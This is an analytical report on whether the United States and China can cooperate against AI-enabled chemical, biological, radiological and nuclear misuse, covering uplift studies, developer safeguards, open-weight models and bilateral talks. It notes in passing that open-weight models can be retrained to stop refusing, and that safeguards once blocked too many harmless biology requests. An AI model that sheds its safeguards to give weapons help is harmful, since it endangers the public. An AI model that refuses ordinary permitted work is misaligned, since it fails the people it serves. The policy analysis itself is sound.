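# Cooperation between rival states on AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

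## How much does AI add to the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons kill or injure with poison, disease, scattered radioactive material or a nuclear explosion. For most of the past century, people worried mainly about what governments might do with them. Non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminals and lone individuals acting without a government's direction, have rarely managed to build one. General-purpose AI systems may change that. They answer technical questions in ordinary language for little money, and a model that a company releases in one country can help an attacker in any other. The United States and China have the strongest AI industries but are rivals. Whether they can assess and reduce this danger together is an open question, and the answer depends heavily on how large the danger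 is.

Misuse here means a person or group deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, as distinct from a system failing or acting on its own. Researchers measure the danger as uplift, which is how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI system than with other available means, such as the internet. A model that only repeats what a good search would find provides little uplift. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers run capability evaluations on these models to test what they can do, or help a user do, on tasks relevant to weapons. They also add safeguards to keep the models from giving dangerous help, such as training a model to refuse or using a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and blocks some of them. Such classifiers work only while the developer controls the computers running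 the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model), and the developer can then neither control its use nor recall it.

### Material and skill

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the highly enriched uranium or plutonium for its explosive core. Making either takes large industrial plants that only states have built. The basic physics has been public for decades, and a terrorist group without fissile material could not build a bomb even with excellent technical advice.

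Biological weapons are nearly the reverse. The starting quantity can be small because living organisms multiply, and the equipment overlaps with what universities and companies use every day. Competence is scarcer, because it requires knowing which steps to take, having the manual skill to carry them out, and understanding why an attempt failed.

Chemical weapons fall between biological and nuclear weapons. A poison does not multiply, so quantity matters, and governments control trade in many of the ingredients, but production also takes trained chemists. Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are closer to nuclear weapons because they require little science and the hard part is getting a strong radioactive source. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and graduate scientists, tried both chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s.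 Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, while its biological attempts are not known to have killed anyone.

An AI model supplies knowledge and advice but not materials such as uranium. It therefore probably matters most for biological weapons, next for chemical ones and least for nuclear ones, at least for non-state actors (a state with a weapons programme has its own scientists). This ranking is inferred from what makes each type of weapon hard to build. The main public experiments are all in biology, and there is little open measurement to test the ranking for the other three types. In a much-cited chemical example, an AI drug-discovery tool redirected to look for toxic molecules proposed 40,000 in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). Someone would still have to make the substance to produce a weapon, and the same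 article reports that many scientists consider present controls sufficient.

### On the screen and at the bench

AI models overtook human experts on written tests some time ago. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, across several such tests, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the novices with AI did only about half as well on the virology test as the models did alone, so much of a model's ability is lost when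 an untrained person has to ask the questions and judge the answers.

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the first sizeable test of how much of AI's help carries over to laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus. They received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

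The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in the routine skill of keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but even that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they stalled. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. They built that model after seeing how few people had finished, and its 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that includes both a moderate hindrance and well over a doubling.

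Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* draws "some confidence" from this result that there was no large effect on the hardest measure. That seems about right, though the confidence should be limited. The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial also left out steps such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so its tasks were easier than a real attacker's. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and an attacker might be more practised. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

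The models tested are also old now. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has been made public, and the closest thing to newer evidence is a reanalysis of the 2025 records. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the think-tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Participants began that task by choosing materials and a method, which needed only a computer. In the original count, 60 people in the AI group got as far as asking for materials, and 56 of them asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so poor practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempts and four more used the wrong method, often after bad advice from the model. That left 29 who could have succeeded,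 of whom 12 (41%) did.

This matters because each new generation of models gives better advice but does not improve users' manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so they think a new trial might find more uplift. They may be right, but they acknowledge that the 41% is an upper bound. It is unknown how the other 31 participants would have fared with the right materials, and those who chose well may have been abler to begin with. More broadly, many writers treat tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing, as the last barrier against amateurs, but *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and SecureBio colleagues, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak safeguard.

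### Where developers draw the line

Developers have had to decide on safeguards without waiting for a better trial. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened theirs because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, and high test scores were a major factor in those decisions, according to Hindustan Times.

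Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. "CB-2" covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

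In the card for a sister model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, so it assumes as a precaution that the model does. The company has not shown that a science graduate with Claude can build a weapon, but it can no longer rule this out. It therefore applies the matching safeguards: classifiers, controls on who may be exempted from them, rewards for outsiders who find holes, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, it calls the remaining risk low but "not negligible". It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, as passing CB-1, so the concern is no longer limited to the largest systems.

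The judgement on CB-2 depends heavily on a few experts. Biologists who worked with a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards gave it a median uplift score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that a model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. None of Anthropic's experts has yet given any model a 4, the score for a world-leading authority. The experts found few new ideas in Mythos 5.1's answers, as well as guesses presented as figures and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Yet the same card describes an exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease in which all the teams used the model, and graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the generalist teams' plans. In an outside review of the public evidence, MCNAIR notes how much the determination depends on such human-run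 evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the year's changes.

Safeguards can also hinder biologists doing legitimate work. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless, but it kept its bar on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same work can be used for medicine or to cause harm (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

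The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and many others (2026) is the broadest independent review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each named a member of its advisory panel. According to Inside Privacy, a legal news site, the report finds that AI systems can lower some barriers by writing laboratory instructions, helping to troubleshoot experiments and answering technical questions. It also finds "substantial uncertainty" about how much this adds to the real risk, because such weapons are difficult to produce in practice.

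### From a score to an attack

The uncertainty persists because model tests and laboratory trials each capture only part of what an attack requires. A test shows that a model can correctly answer a question framed by an expert. A laboratory trial adds a person, who may ask the wrong question, believe a wrong answer or make mistakes in the physical work. An attack also requires intent, money, materials, premises, secrecy and a product that survives storage and delivery, all in one undertaking.

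Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if a plan has seven steps and each has an even chance of working, the whole plan succeeds less than 1% of the time, and help with one or two steps changes little. That is correct, but gains at many steps multiply too. If AI raised the chance of success at one step by the 1.4 times of the Active Site estimate, the total would still be only about 1%. If it did so at all seven, the total would be about 8%, more than ten times the starting figure. The disagreement is therefore about how many of the steps AI helps with. Olvera thinks most of them are physical and will stay hard. The trial offers her some support, since the estimated gain in its model for the three core tasks together was 1.3 times, no higher than for one typical task, although the interval around that number is also wide. The seven-step calculation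 also leaves out that a patient group can retry steps that fail.

No AI-enabled biological attack on the feared scale has happened, so attacks provide almost no data on the risk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives this as one reason informed people still disagree about how worried to be. Few people want to kill on that scale, and those who do seldom have the training. MIT Technology Review reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, but asking shows curiosity or intent and is weak evidence of ability.

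Governments, like developers, act mainly on capability evaluations, largely because developers can run them before releasing a model. The Active Site trial, by contrast, ran for eight weeks and its results came out six months after the last session, by which time newer models had overtaken those it had studied. Developers do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic describes how it assesses catastrophic risks in a document written to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Some governments also run their own tests, in the United States through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials therefore receive a score, or an expert panel's rating, for the part of the problem that is easiest to measure. Turning that into a probability of attack requires assumptions about all the later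 steps, so two governments could accept the same score and still disagree widely about the danger.

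## Do rival states share an interest in preventing this misuse?

Rival governments can both want to prevent an AI-assisted attack even if they disagree about how likely one is. A contagious disease released in China or the United States would probably reach the other country, whoever released it and whichever company's AI model they used. Governments that have or once had chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons also have a reason to keep them from private groups, because they cannot deter a small hidden group the way they can deter another state.

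US and Chinese officials have both expressed an interest in preventing this misuse. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that planned talks on AI would seek practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as Semafor reported. China's 2021 biosecurity law bans making or possessing biological weapons, partly to prevent bioterrorism, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

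Any government can easily condemn terrorism, so such statements are weak evidence of a shared interest. A more detailed case comes from a Track 2 dialogue (talks between outside experts only) that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by members of both delegations, Chan points out that American and Chinese companies make the vast majority of the top models, so these two countries can do more about misuse than any others. In a reply, Zheng Lefeng writes that the two countries see much the same threats. Much of the answer to sceptics depends on his proposal to limit the aim to keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors, leaving each country's own AI development alone.

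### The least protected model

If American models refuse a dangerous request and a Chinese model answers it, or the reverse, an attacker will use the model that answers. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes common guidelines on what models in both countries should refuse.

Open-weight models make this misuse harder to prevent, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's classifier and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that the resulting danger threatens all states, which gives the United States and China a reason to agree on common norms.

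The safeguards on a closed model, which runs only on its developer's computers, therefore delay misuse, but probably not for long. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. They measured this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

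Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, slightly above GPT-5's 150. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same year that it tightened its biological safeguards, and a model of about the same overall ability is now free to download. No agreement between governments can recall that model, so an agreement could affect only later releases.

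The four-month figure does not predict when an attack will happen, because the index measures general ability and a model with a high score may still be weak in virology. The score for Kimi K2.6 is also uncertain (Epoch's range runs from 148 to 159), and the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear effect on novices. But the estimate suggests that Washington cannot protect Americans for long by regulating American companies alone. Beijing has a similar problem, since nothing prevents someone from using a Chinese open-weight model to attack China.

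### The weakest-link game

A simple game shows why a shared interest may not be enough. Suppose that each country loses 1 by adopting safeguards and gains 3 only if both adopt them, because otherwise attackers turn to the unprotected models. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If both countries adopt safeguards, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. A country that adopts them alone gets −1, and a country that does not adopt them gets 0. Economists call this a weakest-link game because the weaker of the two efforts determines how safe everyone is.

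An outcome is stable if neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. When both have safeguards, a country that drops them lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. When neither has safeguards, a country that adopts them alone lowers its payoff from 0 to −1. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although both countries are better off when both have safeguards. They could remain without safeguards simply because neither expects the other to adopt them.

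If a country thinks the other will adopt safeguards with probability p, adopting them itself is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average. It therefore expects to gain from adopting whenever p is above one third. In this version of the game, talks can help a lot by giving each side some assurance about the other's plans, without either side having to pay or threaten the other.

Rivalry can change the payoffs. Suppose a country without safeguards gains an advantage worth 2.5 when only its rival has them, perhaps because its companies release models sooner and win customers. The payoffs are then as follows.

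| Choices | Weakest-link game | With an edge of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt safeguards | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one adopts them | −1 for the adopter, 0 for the other | −1 for the adopter, 2.5 for the other |
| Neither adopts them | 0 each | 0 each |

Refusing safeguards now yields 2.5 instead of 2 if the other country adopts them, and 0 instead of −1 if it does not. Refusing is better in either case, so both countries refuse and get 0, although each would get 2 if both adopted safeguards. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Assurance no longer solves the problem, because even a country that is certain the other will adopt safeguards does better by refusing them.

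Mutual safeguards stop being stable when the edge passes 2. An edge below 2 leaves them stable but makes them harder to reach. With an edge of 1, a country will adopt safeguards only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to adopt them too. With an edge of 1.5, it must think the probability is above two thirds.

Countries in a prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate if they face the same choice repeatedly and each would drop its safeguards after catching the other cheating. With these numbers, a country that cheats gains 0.5 per round until the other side notices, then loses 2 per round. Cheating is therefore more tempting when it is likely to go undetected for longer, and missing safeguards are harder to detect than missile silos.

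Whether the United States and China are playing a weakest-link game or a prisoner's dilemma probably depends on what each would have to give up. A narrow agreement to refuse help with a short list of dangerous tasks is closer to the weakest-link game, because companies should lose few customers by refusing. They could still lose some, as Anthropic found when its filters blocked too many harmless biology questions. A broad agreement that banned the release of strong open-weight models would be closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because companies would lose far more, especially Chinese ones, which rely on such releases to spread their models abroad.

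The game also leaves out some benefits of acting alone. Safeguards on the best closed models deny attackers those models for some months and stop people who do not look for an alternative. If that were worth 1.5 to a country, it would benefit from adopting safeguards whether or not the other country did, at least if refusing brought no advantage. American companies added safeguards without any agreement with China, which suggests they saw some benefit or feared blame or regulation. A third country could also become the weakest link, which is why Zheng regards cooperation between the United States and China as necessary but far from sufficient.

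### Accusations of weapons programmes

These governments' claims about each other's weapons complicate the idea of a shared interest. In its yearly review of arms control compliance, the U.S. State Department (2025) assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, which the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids. It also assessed that Iran has not given up its intention to develop biological agents for offensive purposes.

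Its finding on China was weaker. The department said that research by Chinese military medical institutions on toxins with potential weapons uses "raises concerns" about compliance. It also said it could not determine whether China had eliminated an older weapons programme, which it believes ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s. The department thinks China is probably able to use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications.

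China says it has never had an active biological weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country has always met its obligations and calls for a mechanism to verify that all members of the convention comply. Early in Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine, ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian alleged that the United States had 26 biological laboratories and related facilities in Ukraine and that the Pentagon controlled 336 laboratories in 30 countries, according to TRT World's *China seeks details of 'US-run biolabs' in Ukraine*.

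Russia has made similar charges for years. Ukraine's foreign ministry replies that the laboratories do ordinary diagnostic, research and public health work, and that formal consultations among the convention's members in 2022 confirmed none of the accusations, according to LB.ua's *МЗС спростувало чергові маніпуляції про біолабораторії в Україні* (2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, nevertheless said in a September 2026 speech that several states' military-biological activities abroad raised serious questions. He also named terrorist use of biological agents as a danger, according to *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Russia also dismisses American findings. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman called the 2021 compliance report "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

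A dispute over nuclear testing shows how hard such charges are to settle. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of hiding its tests from seismic monitors. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that the head of the international test-ban organisation replied that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test that day. But the organisation's head added that the network can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The American official who made the charge had spoken of Chinese preparations for tests in the hundreds of tons, so the network could have missed one. A second US official later called a small seismic event recorded in Kazakhstan a "probable explosion". China's ambassador called the accusation unfounded and a pretext for the United States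 to resume its own testing, according to *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The practical worry about AI cooperation is that telling a rival what a model can do might teach the rival's weapons scientists something. The usual reply is to limit cooperation to preventing misuse by non-state actors. A state with a secret weapons programme still does not want terrorists to have the same weapons, and because it already employs specialists, it gains less from a general-purpose model than an amateur would. On this view, Washington and Beijing can work on terrorism without first agreeing on what happened in 2020 or the 1980s.

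That is a good reply on the question of shared interest, but it does not remove the worry. Knowing how to get past a safeguard helps states as well as terrorists, so the two sides would have to withhold some information from each other, and testing could still reveal secrets. The limit also excludes North Korea because it is a state, even though, if the American assessment is right, it has a weapons programme and could benefit from better technical advice. The line between states and private groups is not always clear either. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, notes that models, data and skilled people move easily between the two.

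### Containment, stalling and chips

Many Chinese officials suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". They have some grounds for suspicion, because the United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and many American policymakers describe AI as a race that only one country can win. A limit that looks neutral may also mainly affect one side, as a limit on open-weight models would.

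Some Americans who favour talks give Beijing further reason for caution. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who defended dialogue as a way to see China's successes and failures in AI. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but a Chinese official reading it would hardly want to share more.

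Chinese scholars who support cooperation tend to set conditions to address the fear that it would be used to contain China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants exchanges on incidents and testing methods to be mutual, and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment rules defined by the United States alone, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She also warns against using AI security as a general reason to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects where both sides clearly face the same risk. An agreement limited to non-state actors would not require either country to cap its chips, its computing power or the general ability of its models. That makes the charge of containment less plausible,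 provided the list of forbidden uses stays short.

Some in Washington suspect Beijing's motives for talking. They expect China to offer very little and to use long negotiations to delay changes it dislikes, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety. He adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as wanting to look responsible. Past agreements add to this suspicion. In 2015 the two countries promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking with the intent of helping their own companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent, and Kimmel calls the result short-lived and unenforceable. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Two other senators, one from each party, were open to talks.

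Kimmel agrees with much of this but does not think it makes cooperation on safety hopeless. He would leave export controls to the economic talks that already deal with them, accept that the two sides will never agree on censorship, and work on the dangers that threaten both. Stalling also does less harm here than in a trade negotiation. Unless the United States has promised to wait, it loses little from a delay because it can test models and improve safeguards at home while the talks continue.

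A related fear is that Beijing will offer safety measures in return for access to chips. At the 2024 Geneva talks, the Chinese delegation soon turned the conversation to export controls. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) recommends that Washington reject any "chips for safety" deal and considers a grand bargain to ease the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. But he supports a narrow conversation about extreme risks, starting with how to test for them.

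The weakest-link game suggests another reason to keep chips out of a deal on safeguards. If China benefits from safeguards whenever the United States has them too, Washington does not need to offer anything in return for Chinese safeguards. Offering chips would give Beijing a reason to hide its own concern about terrorism in order to get more of them. The offer makes more sense in the prisoner's dilemma, where chips could compensate a country for the advantage it gives up. But more chips would also strengthen China in the wider competition, which Washington is trying to avoid.

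These replies matter only if Beijing takes the danger seriously. In Geneva its delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to people who attended. But runaway AI means a system acting on its own, and deliberate misuse by terrorists is a more familiar problem for any government. Singer also points out that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. Xi spoke of preventing "malicious use" of AI in July 2026, although Kimmel cautions that the two governments can use the same words for different aims.

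### What negotiators and researchers expect

Kimmel also tried to find out which subjects the two countries might be able to discuss productively despite their distrust. For a survey published in 2026, he asked two groups to rate 12 possible topics for an official US-China dialogue on AI safety. The first was seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the second was six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue would lead to meaningful progress, and on its value in reducing serious risks.

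Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. Four topics ranked highest for feasibility and value combined: AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks specific to non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Kimmel thinks the first three rank together because specialists can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align.

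The former officials were much less hopeful about what talks would achieve. They rated only two of the 12 topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an agreement with China, and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. CBRN misuse was not among them. A topic can have a high combined rank because people consider it very important, even if they expect talks on it to fail. The Track 2 group rated nearly every topic as more feasible than the officials did, perhaps because its members had newer knowledge of AI or less experience of seeing negotiations fail.

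With so few participants, small differences in rank between topics mean almost nothing. In a group of seven, one person who changes a score by two points moves the average by almost 0.3. If scores typically differed from the group's average by about one point, the usual 95% margin of error would be roughly 0.9 points in either direction, on a scale only four points long. Even that calculation assumes a random sample, but Kimmel found his participants through his professional connections and, for the Track 2 group, also through referrals. The former officials were all American, so their scores are at best a guess about what Beijing would accept.

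## What have rival governments agreed on AI so far?

The former officials in Kimmel's survey expected little from government talks, and the public record partly supports their view. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but had published no shared commitment to stop AI from helping people build CBRN weapons. An American cabinet member has said he wants the talks to cover this danger, and unofficial expert groups from both countries have written more about it than their governments have.

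The two governments have signed no treaty on AI. The record of what they have agreed on consists of the summaries each side publishes after a meeting and officials' remarks. Both governments probably accept a point that appears in both summaries. An official's account in a television interview is weaker evidence, because the other side may understand the conversation differently and can easily deny the account.

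### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi authorised the first US-China government talks on AI at their meeting near San Francisco in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led for China. Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, led for the United States. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator, and the US Commerce Department sent representatives. China's choice of a diplomat who managed relations with America, rather than a technology specialist like the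 American leaders, suggests that Beijing treated the talks partly as a matter of general US-China relations.

China's summary was friendly in tone but listed familiar positions. China called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

Accounts differ on why the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese found American talk of extreme risks "a bit abstract" because China was focused on spreading AI through its economy rather than racing to build human-level AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing was so unaware of the risks, since Chinese technologists follow American work closely. The newspaper adds that Beijing had won concessions in earlier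 negotiations on other subjects by claiming to be behind.

Sullivan's explanation suggests that talks on CBRN misuse should go better than Geneva did, because terrorism is a less abstract danger. Under Remler's, the choice of subject matters less, since Beijing could use talks on any danger to press for something else. Events in 2026 fit Sullivan's account slightly better. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had prompted the two governments to consider new talks. But that alarm was about cyberattacks, so it does not show that Beijing worries as much about AI and biology.

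Biden and Xi reached the clearest agreement on record in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. China's official summary echoed this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

The White House wording of the agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a country could let AI detect incoming missiles, or even recommend a response, without breaking it. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes warning systems and communications. The agreement concerns weapons that the two states already own and does not address terrorists. Zheng Lefeng, in the Brookings collection, calls it largely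 symbolic but takes it as evidence that rivals can still agree on risks that neither would accept.

Sullivan advised President Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but the team showed little interest. Zheng notes that Trump and Xi called for more cooperation on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025. That call seems to have led to little until the following spring.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

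Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, in particular to keep models from non-state actors. Five days later Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Guo spoke of developing and governing AI for the common good, and TAG24 quotes nothing from him about a protocol or terrorists. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, but this was the newspaper's description, not a joint statement.

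Bessent's aim is also hard to reconcile with the open-weight models already available. He may have meant only the most capable closed models, such as Mythos, but he did not say so.

Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' summaries of the whole Beijing summit and found that both used the word "stability" but meant different things by it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented a set of practical gains, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the relationship. Liu calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity".

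By July the two sides were preparing an AI agenda for Xi's return visit to Washington. Asia Times (2026) reported that the main AI subjects would be the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. The second is an American complaint, since the White House had accused Chinese groups of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the United States had asked for the talks because it feared losing ground. Putting a shared danger and a grievance on one agenda may have made it harder for either side to treat safety separately.

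On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. They mainly discussed trade, and the Chinese state news agency's report, which China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI. So the officials who negotiate tariffs had taken over a subject that diplomats and national security staff had handled in Geneva. This meant that senior officials were paying attention to AI, but also that either side could more easily make cooperation on AI depend on the other's conduct in trade.

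Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet published by the White House, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* summarises the eight-point consensus announced by China. The two accounts compare as follows on AI.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | Intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
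| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To discuss risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel between the two governments | A channel between the two governments |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |

The accounts differ only on what to call the technology. Trump thought "artificial" made it sound fake, and he wrote that Xi seemed to prefer "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position, and it kept using its own term. The name matters little for safety, but the episode shows that one government can announce an agreement that the other does not confirm.

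The commitments are limited. The dialogue obliges the two sides to exchange views, and neither account mentions terrorists or any kind of weapon in connection with AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other. According to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*, Greer told Al Jazeera that it was not even clear whom to call, since most governments have no AI department.

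Neither president sounded eager to go further. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China felt the same. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He answered that China was willing to continue it but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had said much the same in Geneva two years earlier.

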